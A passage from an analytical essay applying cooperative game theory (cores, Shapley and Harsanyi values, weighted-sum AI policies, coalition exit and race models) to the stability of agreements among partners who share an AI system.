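3. If t is positive for some coalition, that coalition would leave. Raise its members' weights and test again.

This works even if the partners have no common currency for paying each other. With a few partners, a computer can try a fine grid of weights.

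Suppose the values in Example 1 are hours of computing time, and x hours are worth √x to each principal, so each extra hour is worth less than the one before. The AI maximises the weighted sum when it allocates hours in proportion to the squares of the weights. Equal weights produce an equal split, so A would leave. Weights of 6 : 5 : 5 give A about 42 hours and the others about 29 each, which no coalition can improve on. Weights of about 7.7 : 5 : 3.9 are also stable, and they reproduce the Shapley value.

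In Example 2 the search fails because the core is empty. Weights only select a point from the efficient set, so they can't create a stable one.

Weights may also fail to select a single point. If the principals valued every hour equally, the AI would give all 100 hours to whoever had the highest weight, and with equal weights every division would tie. Critch notes that the principals may then need to choose a particular point among those that tie, so that each gets at least what it could have without a deal. He suggests altering the utility functions very slightly to curve the edge of the attainable set, much as the square roots do here.

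### When the partners disagree about the future

If the principals share the same beliefs, the AI can treat the weighted sum as its own utility function and maximise it throughout its life. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that Harsanyi's theorem, which researchers often cite to justify combining people's preferences in AI, requires shared beliefs. Governments that share an AI will probably hold different beliefs about the economy, the climate and each other.

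Critch studied what an efficient policy looks like in that case. He wanted to make sharing a system more attractive than racing to build separate ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch was a research fellow, argued in *New paper* (2017) that it matters far less whose values a superintelligence serves than whether it serves anyone's as intended.

In his example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. An even split would give each only 20.

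A robot that looks at the cake and then applies fixed weights can't carry out this plan. Whatever the colour, it gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below 1/3, splits the cake if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two options tie, but even if the robot uses the colour to break the tie, one of the two people can expect no more than 20.

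Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give the general rule. Let h be everything the AI has seen and done so far, o its observations and a its earlier actions. At each step an efficient AI picks the action, or the random mixture of actions, α that maximises

w₁P₁(o | a) E₁[U₁ | h, α] + w₂P₂(o | a) E₂[U₂ | h, α].

P₁(o | a) is the probability principal 1 had assigned in advance to those observations, given those actions. E₁ is the expectation under principal 1's beliefs, assuming the AI keeps following the same rule. An analyst can therefore work backwards from the last step. The AI multiplies each principal's initial weight by the probability that principal had assigned to the observations so far. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling, and Alice gets the cake.

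The proof uses an imaginary coin that lands on side 1 with probability w₁. If it does, the world works as principal 1 believes and only principal 1's utility counts. Otherwise, principal 2's beliefs and utility apply. A policy's expected utility in this imaginary world is w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], so the policy that maximizes it is efficient for the two real principals. The AI can't see the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin landed. Updating on them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives exactly the shifting weights above. If the principals have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, and the weights stay in their original proportion. Critch and Russell allow weights of zero, so their theorem needs the correction for waste that Che and colleagues make.

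Judged from the time of signing, the policy still maximises a sum of both principals' expectations with the original weights. The shift in weights appears only when someone works out what the policy requires at a later moment. A principal that examines the AI then may find that its aims hardly count any more.

### A demonstration on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) programmed a simple agent to follow this rule on a grid that represents a frozen lake. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed it had a 20% chance of slipping to a different square on each move.

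In the first test, moves always succeeded. The agent set off towards goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Principal 1 had been certain that those moves would succeed, while principal 2 had given the eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so principal 1's relative weight had grown about sixfold. In the second test, moves could slip, and the first one did. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero at once and the agent went to goal 2.

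Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing principal's expected reward would change along the way, using 100 simulated continuations from each position. In the first test, principal 2's expected reward was high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. They recognised that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. The principals in the experiment couldn't leave, though, so it shows when the temptation arises but not how real partners would respond.

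### The rain example

A smaller example shows how the temptation affects stability. A and B share one unit of a divisible resource and value every part of it equally. A thinks the chance of rain is 90%, and B thinks it is 10%. With equal initial weights, an efficient AI gives the whole unit to A if it rains and to B if it doesn't. Before the weather is known, each expects 0.9 of the unit, compared with 0.5 from an even split.

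Then it rains, and B has nothing. If B can get 0.3 by leaving, it leaves. When B signed, staying was worth 0.9 to it, so the deal was stable then and became unstable only when the bet was settled.

Suppose A can also get 0.3 by leaving at any time. The partners could limit the bet so that the loser always keeps 0.3.

| Policy | Each expects in advance | Loser's share afterwards | Does the loser stay? |
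|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.5 | No loser | – |
| Winner takes 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.3 | Yes, just |
| Winner takes everything | 0.9 | 0 | No |

The limited bet is better than an even split, but it isn't efficient, and no efficient policy keeps both partners. If B gets something when it rains and A gets something when it is dry, B can trade a little of its share in the rain for the same amount of A's share in the dry, and both will expect to gain. An efficient policy must therefore give B nothing when it rains or A nothing when it is dry, and the partner who gets nothing will leave.

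If only B can leave, suitable weights do exist. Suppose A starts with a weight of 0.1 and B with 0.9. After rain the weights are equal, so the AI can give A 0.7 and B 0.3 without breaking the rule. After a dry day B gets everything. At the start, A expects 0.63 and B expects 0.93. B gets a better deal because it can leave, as members with outside options do in the core.

For a long-lived AI, the partners would have to repeat the coalition test after every possible series of observations. With three partners and ten yes-or-no observations, that means 6 × 1,024 = 6,144 tests for the final step alone. The weights can also change a lot. If A and B each keep their own initial beliefs about rain for every new day, three rainy days in a row make A's weight 729 times B's.

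### Whether commitment solves the problem

Defenders of the weighted sum can reply that binding commitment is part of the bargain. B accepted a bet that it expected to win, and it would have taken everything if the day had been dry. If A expects B to walk out after losing, A won't offer the bet, so the freedom to leave makes each of them 0.24 worse off in advance. Both therefore have a reason to give up that freedom, perhaps through deposits or by splitting the keys to the system so that neither can run it alone. Critch and Russell say their proposal works only if the principals will "uphold the contract after its implicit bets have been settled".

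This is a good reply if the partners can find such a device, but under the efficient policy it would have to be strong. A partner that loses the bet has no future benefits to protect, so the penalty for leaving must be at least as large as its whole outside option, here 0.3. If the partners are states, the government that has to accept the loss may not be the one that made the bet.

It is also doubtful whether the gain from betting is worth so much protection. In the cake example, an observer who thinks red and green equally likely would expect the bet to give each person 15, while an even split would give each 20. Alice and Bob both like the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong. Philippe Mongin, a philosopher and economist, called this sort of agreement "spurious unanimity". Critch assumes that the two know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He accepts that this is unrealistic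 when one of them has seen evidence that the other hasn't, and suggests that Alice might trade some of her weight for Bob's information. Partners who compare their evidence first may have much less reason to bet.

The partners must also report their beliefs honestly. Rewarding accurate predictions doesn't always remove the motive to cheat, though one referee thought it would in NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper by Desai and colleagues (2018). Suppose A and B both think the chance of rain is 90%. Honest reports produce a tie, which the AI might settle with an even split. If A claims 91% instead, its weight is slightly higher after rain, so A gets everything if it rains, and its expected share rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Critch lists this problem as unsolved, along with the incentive to exaggerate one's outside option.

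Another referee doubted that people would insist on efficiency at all, since they often prefer a fair deal to an efficient one that favours someone else. The students in Zurich made that choice when they gave up a point so that all three could have 33. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* likewise argues that other ways of combining preferences may often be better in practice, even for someone who accepts Harsanyi's ideal. Partners in a shared AI could keep the weighted sum for ordinary decisions and guarantee each coalition a minimum, regardless of whose forecasts prove right. They would expect less from the AI when they signed, but a partner who lost a bet would have less reason to leave.

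## Whether influence over an AI can be divided like money

A guaranteed minimum is simple if the partners pay it in money. Guaranteeing a minimum of influence is harder, because an AI with a single policy applies it to all the partners. If the AI refuses to help design weapons, it refuses every partner, and one that wanted such help can't use its third of the influence to get it.

Some partners may also refuse to sell their influence. A government might accept money for computing time, but few governments would accept it for letting an AI teach their schoolchildren a rival's version of history. The assumption of transferable utility is then misleading. A and B might have 100 between them on paper, but only through an AI that gives 90 to A and 10 to B, and they may have no way to divide the total differently.

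### Sets of outcomes instead of totals

A game with non-transferable utility (NTU) replaces the number v(S) with a set V(S), which contains every list of utilities that the coalition S could secure for its members on its own. If S can secure a list, it can also secure any list that gives some members less and none more, since members can always waste something.

Real cases often lie between full transfer and none. In an example from *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games*, two people work together but only one can receive the payment, and a bank charges a fee to transfer part of it to the other.

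*The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) extended the core beyond games with money. A list x in V(N) is in the core if no coalition S has a list in V(S) that gives every member of S more than x does. This test compares A's outcome only with A's other outcomes, so nobody has to add A's utility to B's.

In 1967 the economist Herbert Scarf found a condition that guarantees such a list. A set of coalitions is balanced if it has balancing weights, as in the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. A game is balanced if, whenever every coalition in a balanced set could secure a list x for its own members, x is also in V(N). Scarf proved that every balanced NTU game has a non-empty core. Under transferable utility the condition is also necessary, but in general a game that fails it may still have a non-empty core.

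A stable division can be hard to find even when one is known to exist. *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems* (2009) shows that finding one in a balanced NTU game is PPAD-complete. Problems of this kind always have a solution, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. As with the cost of stability, this is mainly a problem when there are many partners.

### Three partners in a circle

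Suppose each of three partners gets 0 alone. Any two can build an AI, but it will suit one of them better than the other.

| AI built by | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C and A | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No pair can block the joint AI. A would like to leave with B and get 2, but B would still get 1 and has no reason to leave. The same is true of B with C and of C with A.

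Scarf's condition, with a weight of one half on each pair, explains why. A can get at most 1 with C, B at most 1 with A, and C at most 1 with B, so the best list that all three pairs can support is 1 each, which the joint AI provides. The condition also requires that the three together be able to let A and B run their own AI while C stands aside. If the project's rules forbid that, the game isn't balanced, but 1 each is still in the core.

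If the partners can pay each other, the agreement no longer holds. Each pair is worth 3, and so are all three together. A stable division would have to give every pair at least 3, which takes 4.5 in total, so the core is empty. For example, A can pay B half a unit to leave with it, and both end up with 1½.

Without payments, the agreement holds only if the joint AI is worth enough to each partner. If it is worth only 0.9 to each, A and B both gain by leaving. C can then break up that pair by offering B an outcome worth 2, so the core is empty again.

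Influence may also be partly transferable, so that only some of what A gives up reaches B. If the joint AI is worth 1.2 to each member, and leaving together would give A 2 and B 1, then A can give up almost 0.8 and still gain by leaving, while B needs a little over 0.2 to gain. They will therefore leave if more than a quarter of what A gives up reaches B. This threshold rises with the joint AI's value to each member.

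| Worth of the joint AI to each partner | Share of a payment that can reach the recipient before the core is empty |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | The core is empty even without payments |
| 1 | 0% |
| 1.2 | 25% |
| 1.4 | About 67% |
| 1.5 | 100% |

At exactly 1, the agreement is very fragile. B stays only because it gains nothing by leaving, and any favour from A would persuade it to leave. Governments can do each other many favours, including trade concessions and military protection, so I would not rely on a project that is stable only if its members cannot exchange favours.

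### Successors to the Shapley value

Without a common currency, it isn't obvious how to measure a principal's contribution. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, lists three minimum requirements for a rule for doing so. The rule should match the Shapley value when utility is transferable, and it should not depend on the scale used for each player's utility. With two players, it should match the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome with the largest product of the players' gains over having no deal.

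Shapley proposed such a rule in 1969. It works by trial and error:

1. Choose a weight for each principal and multiply its utilities by that weight.
2. Pretend that the weighted utilities are transferable, and let each coalition's value be the highest weighted total it can reach.
3. Calculate the Shapley value, then divide each principal's share by its weight.
4. If the grand coalition can deliver these utilities without any transfers, stop. Otherwise, change the weights and try again.

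John Harsanyi's 1963 rule also involves finding weights, but it credits a smaller coalition only with what its members could share fairly without transfers. Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen later added a third rule, the consistent value. Hart and Mas-Colell (1996) derived it from a bargaining procedure in which a randomly chosen player makes a proposal and may have to drop out if anyone rejects it.

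*A Comparison of Non-Transferable Utility Values* (Hart 2004) compares the three rules in a simple example. The rules can give very different results, as in a game from *A Comparison of NTU Values in a Cooperative Game with Incomplete Information* (Salamanca 2018). With one parameter chosen to give whole numbers, players A and B can each expect a payoff of 48 from working together. Either of them can work with C instead, but then expects only 24 while C expects 72. All three together can only choose one of these two-player projects or draw lots between them.

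| Division | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only division in the core | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Harsanyi's rule | 40 | 40 | 16 |
| Shapley's NTU rule | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Maschler and Owen's rule | 24 | 24 | 48 |

Shapley's rule gives equal shares because every pair's total is 96 and the rule ignores how the pair has to split it. Harsanyi's rule treats A and C as worth only 48 together, since the most they could share equally is 24 each. The consistent value here is the average of what each player gets when A, B and C drop out in turn. C gets 72 if A or B drops out and nothing if C drops out, which averages 48.

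Salamanca based this game on one in Roth's *Values for Games without Sidepayments* (1980), which argued that Shapley's and Harsanyi's rules can both give highly counter-intuitive results. A and B each prefer their own project to anything C can offer, and they can build it without C's permission, so it is hard to see why they would accept 32.

Aumann (1985), in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, replied to Roth's example and a similar one by Wayne Shafer. One defence of equal shares is that A can't be certain of B. If C offers B 24 and B panics and accepts, A gets nothing, so A may want to deal with C first, which might justify giving C something. But suppose C could offer a partner only 1 and would keep 95 for itself. Few people would panic over an offer of 1, yet Shapley's rule would still give C 32. Harsanyi's rule would give C less than 1, which seems much more sensible, while the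 consistent value would give C about 63.

Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, calculated Harsanyi's solution for Roth's and Shafer's examples and found that the difficulties "disappear". That is a fair judgement about who is strong and who is weak, but in Salamanca's game A and B would still each gain 8 by leaving, so partners who adopt Harsanyi's rule can't assume that they will all stay. Harsanyi (1980), in *Comments on Roth's Paper, "Values for Games without Side Payments"*, replied that cooperative solutions in general often have such difficulties.

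Axioms don't settle the choice between the two older rules, Shapley's and Harsanyi's. Aumann (1983), in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, gave a set of axioms for Shapley's. Hart then found that formally identical axioms lead to Harsanyi's if they apply to the payoffs for every coalition, instead of the grand coalition's payoffs alone. Partners who worry about break-ups have a reason to prefer Harsanyi's, since it also accounts for the payoffs in smaller coalitions.

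The weights also call for caution, because those the theory produces may not be the proper exchange rates between the partners' utilities. *Non-Symmetric Cardinal Value Allocations* (Scafuri and Yannelis, 1984) showed that a value of this kind can treat two people with identical preferences and resources very differently.

### Paying for threats

A partner's payoff from acting alone may depend on what the others do to it. Alex Appel's *Unifying Bargaining*, a series of posts on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, examines bargaining rules that account for this. Appel argues that the Shapley value, the Nash solution and the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value are all special cases of one idea. Harsanyi had reached much the same result in 1963.

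With two players and transferable utility, the CoCo value gives

A: (M + D)/2
B: (M − D)/2

M is the largest total A and B can produce together. D is the result of an imaginary contest in which A tries to make its own utility minus B's as large as possible, and B tries to make it as small as possible. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains that with more players, the payoffs come from contests of this kind between each coalition and everyone outside it.

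Suppose a joint AI is worth 10. If talks fail, A can compete in the ordinary way by building its own AI, which gives A 4 and B 2. A can instead spend money to cut off B's supply of chips, which leaves A with 3 and B with 0. Let D be A's payoff minus B's if talks fail. Under ordinary competition, D = 2 and the shares would be 6 and 4. Under the blockade, D = 3, so the CoCo shares are 6.5 and 3.5. Threatening the blockade therefore raises A's share by 0.5, even though carrying it out would leave A with 1 less than ordinary competition would.

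This may be a realistic prediction, but it is a dangerous rule for a shared AI because it gives governments a reason to invest in the ability to hurt their partners. Appel's later proposal, the ROSE value, is meant to make bargaining depend less on threats. It requires that each player do at least as well as they would if a randomly chosen player dictated the outcome. However, there can be several ROSE values where there is only one CoCo value, so the partners may still have to bargain over which one to use.

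CoCo values also assume that the players can pay each other. For games without payments, Appel uses weights, as Harsanyi and Shapley did. Appel, writing as Diffractor in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, stresses that anyone can recover these weights from an efficient outcome alone. Partners could therefore check how much weight a proposed policy gives their aims, regardless of the treaty's wording. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) strengthens the link between the approaches by showing that the Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies a CoCo axiom and does not depend on the players' utility scales.

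### Making influence partly transferable

Computing time is the easiest part of a shared AI to divide. Each partner could have a quota of hours to use for its own purposes or trade with the others. Shapley proved that a market of this general kind is balanced, so it has a non-empty core even without money. In his model, any group can redistribute what its members own, and no one considers a mix of two bundles worse than both.

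The proof works by averaging. If each pair can give its members bundles they like, the grand coalition can give A half of its bundle from AB and half of its bundle from CA, and do the same for B and C. This uses exactly the hours that the three partners own, and each partner likes the mixture at least as much as the worse of its two bundles. So the grand coalition can match what the pairs could do. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (2025) gives conditions under which a similar result holds for partners who pool resources to produce something.

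This averaging fails for a single policy. The three pairs' weights add up to 1½, and one AI can't follow each of three policies half the time. In the circular example, it could instead follow each pair's policy a third of the time, which would give every partner (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1.

Separately tuned models could do better. Suppose each partner splits its resources equally between two models, one shared with each neighbour. If half the resources produce half the benefit, A gets 1 from its model with B and ½ from its model with C. Everyone gets 1½, and no pair can improve on that even with payments. *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* describes a related idea, the fractional core, in which a stable outcome can combine several overlapping coalitions. Every NTU game has a non-empty fractional core, even if its ordinary core is empty.

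The assumption about halves is strong. Training a large model has costs that don't shrink when fewer people use it, so the partners would probably share a base model and each tune a copy. They would still have to agree on the base model's safety limits, and a partner with its own tuned copy might find it easier to leave. Separate tuning also wouldn't resolve conflicts in the outside world. If A's model negotiates for lower fish quotas and B's for higher ones, the partners' disagreement continues in those negotiations.

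Cash and equity compensate those who dislike the policy without changing it. Suppose A and B can get 2 each by themselves, and the only joint policy worth having gives A 9 and B 1. B will leave unless A pays it. A payment of 3 gives them 6 and 4, and both stay. Even a very wasteful payment would work. If A gave up 5 for B to gain 1, A would still have 4 and B would have 2, as much as it could get by itself. Equity can also compensate B, over a longer period, but B has to trust that the AI will earn something and that A will not change the accounts.

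Payments make a project more stable when the partners who gain from its policies can compensate those who lose, but less stable when partners who would gain from leaving can pay the others they need to join them. Ideally, payments would work only inside the project. Hours on the joint machines come close if they expire when their holder leaves, because one partner can use them to persuade another to stay but not to lure it away. Banning payments inside the project would be a poor alternative because it would stop partners from compensating each other for unwelcome policies, while those planning to leave could still make whatever deals they liked.

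Partners would also have to find out which aims the others would not give up for any payment. A partner that would accept 3 has good reason to claim that no amount is enough, and a government can make that claim more believable by writing it into law. The others may believe a false claim and change the policy to suit that partner when a payment would have cost them less, or they may dismiss a true claim as a bluff and lose the partner permanently.

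## What a group gains by leaving

What a partner gets after leaving a shared AI project depends partly on what the others do. If they go on developing AI carefully, it may benefit from their caution without contributing to it, but if they hurry to beat it, everyone may end up worse off. Because v(S) is a single number, it can't describe both cases.

Economists call such side effects externalities. To allow for them, Robert Thrall and William Lucas proposed in 1963 giving a coalition a separate value for each way everyone else might group together. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) writes this value as V(S, π), where S is the coalition and π lists all the groups that have formed.

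Example 4 has three equal blocs.

| Who works together | What they get |
|---|---|
| All three | 100 in total |
| Two, with one alone | 50 for the pair, 40 for the one alone |
| Nobody | 20 each |

A bloc that leaves the joint project gets 40 if the other two stay together, because it can copy the safety research they pay for, but only 20 if they split up. If each bloc expects the others to stay together, no division of the 100 is stable, since each would need at least 40, or 120 in total. If each expects the others to split up, any division that gives every bloc between 20 and 50 is stable, including equal shares of 33⅓.

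### What the leavers expect

Game theorists have defined several versions of the core, which differ in what a departing group assumes about the others. In the alpha-core and beta-core, which Robert Aumann defined in 1959, the group assumes that the others will do it as much harm as they can. Under alpha, the group counts only on what it can guarantee before it knows what the others will do. Under beta, it counts on what the others can't prevent when they have to move first.

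Suppose a departing bloc can buy chips from either of two suppliers, and the remaining blocs can block only one of them. If the departing bloc has to sign a contract first, the others block the supplier it chose and it gets 5. If the others have to act first, it buys from the supplier they left open and gets 15.

The gamma-core assumes that when a group leaves, the remaining members stop cooperating and each act in their own interest. Under the delta assumption, they stay together as one group.

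| Assumption | What the others do | Leaver gets | Are equal shares stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Their worst, after seeing its move | 5 | Yes |
| Beta | Their worst, but they move first | 15 | Yes |
| Gamma | Split up | 20 | Yes |
| Delta | Stay together | 40 | No |

*Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) notes that alpha and beta usually produce large cores. This shouldn't reassure partners much, because blocking a supplier costs money and the leaver may doubt that the remaining partners would do it.

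A leaver may also be unsure whether the others will stay together. If it thinks they will with probability p, it expects 20 + 20p, so it accepts 33⅓ as long as p is at most ⅔. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos study such beliefs and show that, with identical players, equal shares can remain stable as the number of players grows if departing groups think those left behind will find it increasingly hard to organise themselves. These beliefs don't have to be correct, so a project could hold together because of a mistake and break up when someone notices it.

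### The dispute over environmental treaties

Economists have argued for more than thirty years about which assumption is right for agreements to reduce pollution. In *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, Tulkens (1997) called the two sides the "small stable coalitions" thesis and the "grand stable coalition" thesis.

Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), a founding work on the pessimistic side, found in two different models that treaties can achieve little when many countries share a resource. Chander and Tulkens's *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities* (1997) reached the opposite conclusion by constructing a treaty, with payments between countries, that no group would do better to leave.

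A simple model of AI safety shows how both can be right. Ten developers each choose how much caution to exercise. Each unit of caution adds 1 to every developer's payoff, and exercising q units subtracts q²/2 from a developer's own payoff. A developer acting alone counts only its own benefit and exercises 1 unit. The members of a group of s developers count the benefit to all s of them, so each exercises s units. Each member's payoff is then 10 − s + s²/2, and each outsider's is 10 − s + s² − ½.

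| Size of the group | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | – |
| 9 | 41½ | 81½ |
| 8 | 34 | 65½ |
| 7 | 27½ | 51½ |
| 6 | 22 | 39½ |
| 5 | 17½ | 29½ |
| 4 | 14 | 21½ |
| 3 | 11½ | 15½ |
| 2 | 10 | 11½ |
| No group | 9½ | 9½ |

If all ten developers cooperate, each gets 50. A developer would get 81½ by leaving if the other nine continued without it, so it leaves. Members of any group of four or more also gain by leaving. A member of a group of three gets 11½ whether it stays or leaves, so three is the largest group that can stay together. The limit would still be three with a hundred developers.

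If any departure ends cooperation among those left behind, a developer who leaves alone gets 9½ instead of 50, and even nine leaving together get only 41½ each. No group then gains by leaving, so the agreement among all ten is in the gamma-core.

Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, trace the dispute between pessimists and optimists to what each side assumes happens after a country leaves. The pessimists ask whether one country would gain by leaving while the rest of the coalition carries on, and they typically find stable treaties of two or three countries. The optimists assume that a departure destroys the whole agreement.

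Barrett considered the threat of a general break-up not credible, because the nine remaining developers in the example would cut their own payoffs from 41½ to 9½ to punish the one that left. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, replied that the threat is rational for members who look further ahead, because it stops anyone from leaving. If the table shows yearly payoffs, each of the nine loses 32 in a one-year break-up. If the break-up brings the tenth developer back, each then gains 8½ a year and recovers the loss in just under four years.

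They accept that tolerating a departure may be rational if the country that leaves is unimportant. For a shared AI, this means that the members' threat to split up is least effective at keeping minor members from leaving. A partner with the only chip factory matters much more, but its departure could also make the remaining members need each other more, which would weaken the threat.

Work from 2006 by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, described by Grabisch and colleagues, takes a position between the two sides. It lets countries consider whether their departure would lead others to leave or join. In the ten-developer example, suppose each member works out where the departures would stop, and stays if it would gain nothing by going. A group of four shrinks to three, because the leaver gets 15½ instead of 14. A group of five holds, because one departure would lead to a second, and the first leaver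 would get 15½ instead of 17½. Groups of six and seven shrink to five, a group of eight holds, and groups of nine and ten shrink to eight. So eight of the ten developers can sustain an agreement, far more than three, though the two outsiders each get almost twice as much as a member.

Real departures have mostly resembled the pessimists' case. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement, and the remaining countries kept both agreements in force. A shared AI may differ, since partners can shut a leaver out of a computer system more easily than they can deny it a cleaner atmosphere. Grabisch and colleagues find that in a model where countries join and leave one at a time, a cost of leaving can make the stable group larger, as the exit charges discussed earlier would.

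### When the remaining partners are rivals

In the pollution models, a group that leaves benefits when the others work together. But its former partners may compete with it for customers or military advantage, in which case it would prefer them divided.

Suppose A receives 40 from a joint project, and B and C receive 30 each. If A leaves, it gets 45 if B and C split up and 25 if they pool their resources against it. A therefore stays only if it expects B and C to remain together. Their threat to unite is easier to believe than a threat to split up, because they have their own reasons to unite against a strong rival. A partner's best forecast of what it would get alone therefore depends on whether its former partners would mainly protect it or compete with it, and with AI they might do both.

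Competition can also endanger everyone. The best-known model of this is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises and extends. Each team i has a capability cᵢ and chooses a safety level sᵢ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest cᵢ − sᵢ wins. The winner's safety level determines the probability of a disaster, in which every team gets nothing.

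If the teams know each other's capabilities and care only about winning, a leader that is 0.6 ahead of the runner-up can maintain a safety level of up to 0.6, which leaves at least a 40% risk of disaster. If it were any more careful, the runner-up could win by being less careful. If the runner-up valued a safe victory by the leader half as much as its own, the leader could double its safety level for any given lead, up to the maximum of 1.

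This makes splitting a joint project dangerous even if no capability is lost. Suppose the project is 0.6 ahead of an outside rival and breaks into two teams that are only 0.1 apart, both still ahead of the rival. The leading team can then maintain a safety level of only 0.1 without losing its lead. If the prize is worth 100, the joint project could expect 60, but the stronger team can expect only 10 and the weaker one nothing. A team that foresees this would rather stay for a share worth 11. It may leave anyway if it believes its former partners will remain careful. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, and former partners would know a great deal about each other's.

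In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers that ignore safety procedures move faster but bear the risk alone. Under that assumption, the remaining partners lose less from a reckless departure than they would if everyone shared the risk, so they have less reason to pay the leaver to stay.

### Leaving in secret

A partner may keep its seat in the project while it builds a second system in secret. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements policed by AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove or restrict what the chips do. In their model, two powers each get 1 if both keep an agreement. If one breaks it and the other finds out, both race. The agreement is stable if

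W × (1 − d) × p < 1,

where W is the value of winning the race, d is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the side that cheated first wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe.

As an example, Aarne and Petrie take W = 1.5 and d = 0.1. Cheating is then worthwhile only if it gives a better than 74% chance of winning, which they think unlikely if the chips reveal violations quickly. This threshold depends heavily on W, the value of winning, and falls to 56% if W is 2. They also recognise that states would probably prefer defeat by a rival to a catastrophe. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in their main example falls from 74% to about 68%.

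The formula also gives the concession needed to keep a leading country in the agreement. A leader with an 80% chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from a race, so it needs slightly more than the 1 it gets from the agreement. Its rival expects only 0.27 from a race and could offer the leader a concession worth 0.1. Aarne and Petrie suggest concessions of this kind, but their model has only two players, so it can't show whether several remaining partners would stay together after another country left.

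How the agreement works also affects p. If the chips only report violations, the other side can respond as soon as it sees one, which keeps p close to one half. If the chips block violations and a country finds a way around the block, its rivals are still bound by the rules while it moves ahead. Aarne and Petrie think this could make an agreement that blocks violations less stable than one that only reports them.

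### Whether fear of disaster prevents a race

In their formula, cheating is never worthwhile, whatever the chance of winning, once d exceeds 1 − 1/W, which is one third when W is 1.5. They call this unrealistic, because a country that was nearly certain to win could slow down and reduce the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that rivals may race however large the shared catastrophe is. If the other side will deploy a dangerous system anyway, a country that waits faces the same disaster with no chance of the prize.

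The two models differ over what causes the rival to race. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the rival races only because the agreement has been broken, so keeping it avoids the danger. A country that expects a race regardless has much less to lose by starting one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this expectation is partly self-fulfilling, since racing makes opponents more likely to race. It also argues that advocates of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing isn't in a country's own interest. A shared project could make that view more convincing by letting each partner see that the others aren't preparing to leave, but this openness would also reveal who was falling behind.

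Future benefits can hold partners in place as well. Robin Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, models developers who repeatedly choose whether to share what they learn. Cooperation can last if

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P),

where δ is how much a developer values the next period relative to this one. C is its payoff per period from cooperating, D its payoff in the period when it cheats, and P its payoff per period once the others punish it. If these are 5, 8 and 2, δ must be at least one half. Young proposes a consortium that pools its models and cuts off violators within 72 hours.

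Young only sketches the proofs. The main one relies on a theorem for games in which everyone can observe what has happened, but the audits in the model miss a fifth of the violations they examine. A larger problem is that the formula assumes there will always be a next period. If one AI could give its owner a permanent advantage, the others might never have the chance to punish it.

Leaving does not have to start a race, however. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, compares building one joint system with agreeing to build separate systems that can bargain with each other safely. Torges prefers a joint system because separately developed AIs may use incompatible criteria for an acceptable deal. But Torges also expects separate systems to be easier to govern, and notes that nobody would gain by abandoning a shared standard once everyone used it. If partners agreed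 on such a standard in advance, a departure would do less damage but would also be more attractive.

### Departures and exit rights among AI companies

In 2021 Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which announced that May that it had raised $124 million. A group of skilled people could evidently leave a leading developer without taking its computers and raise money for new ones.

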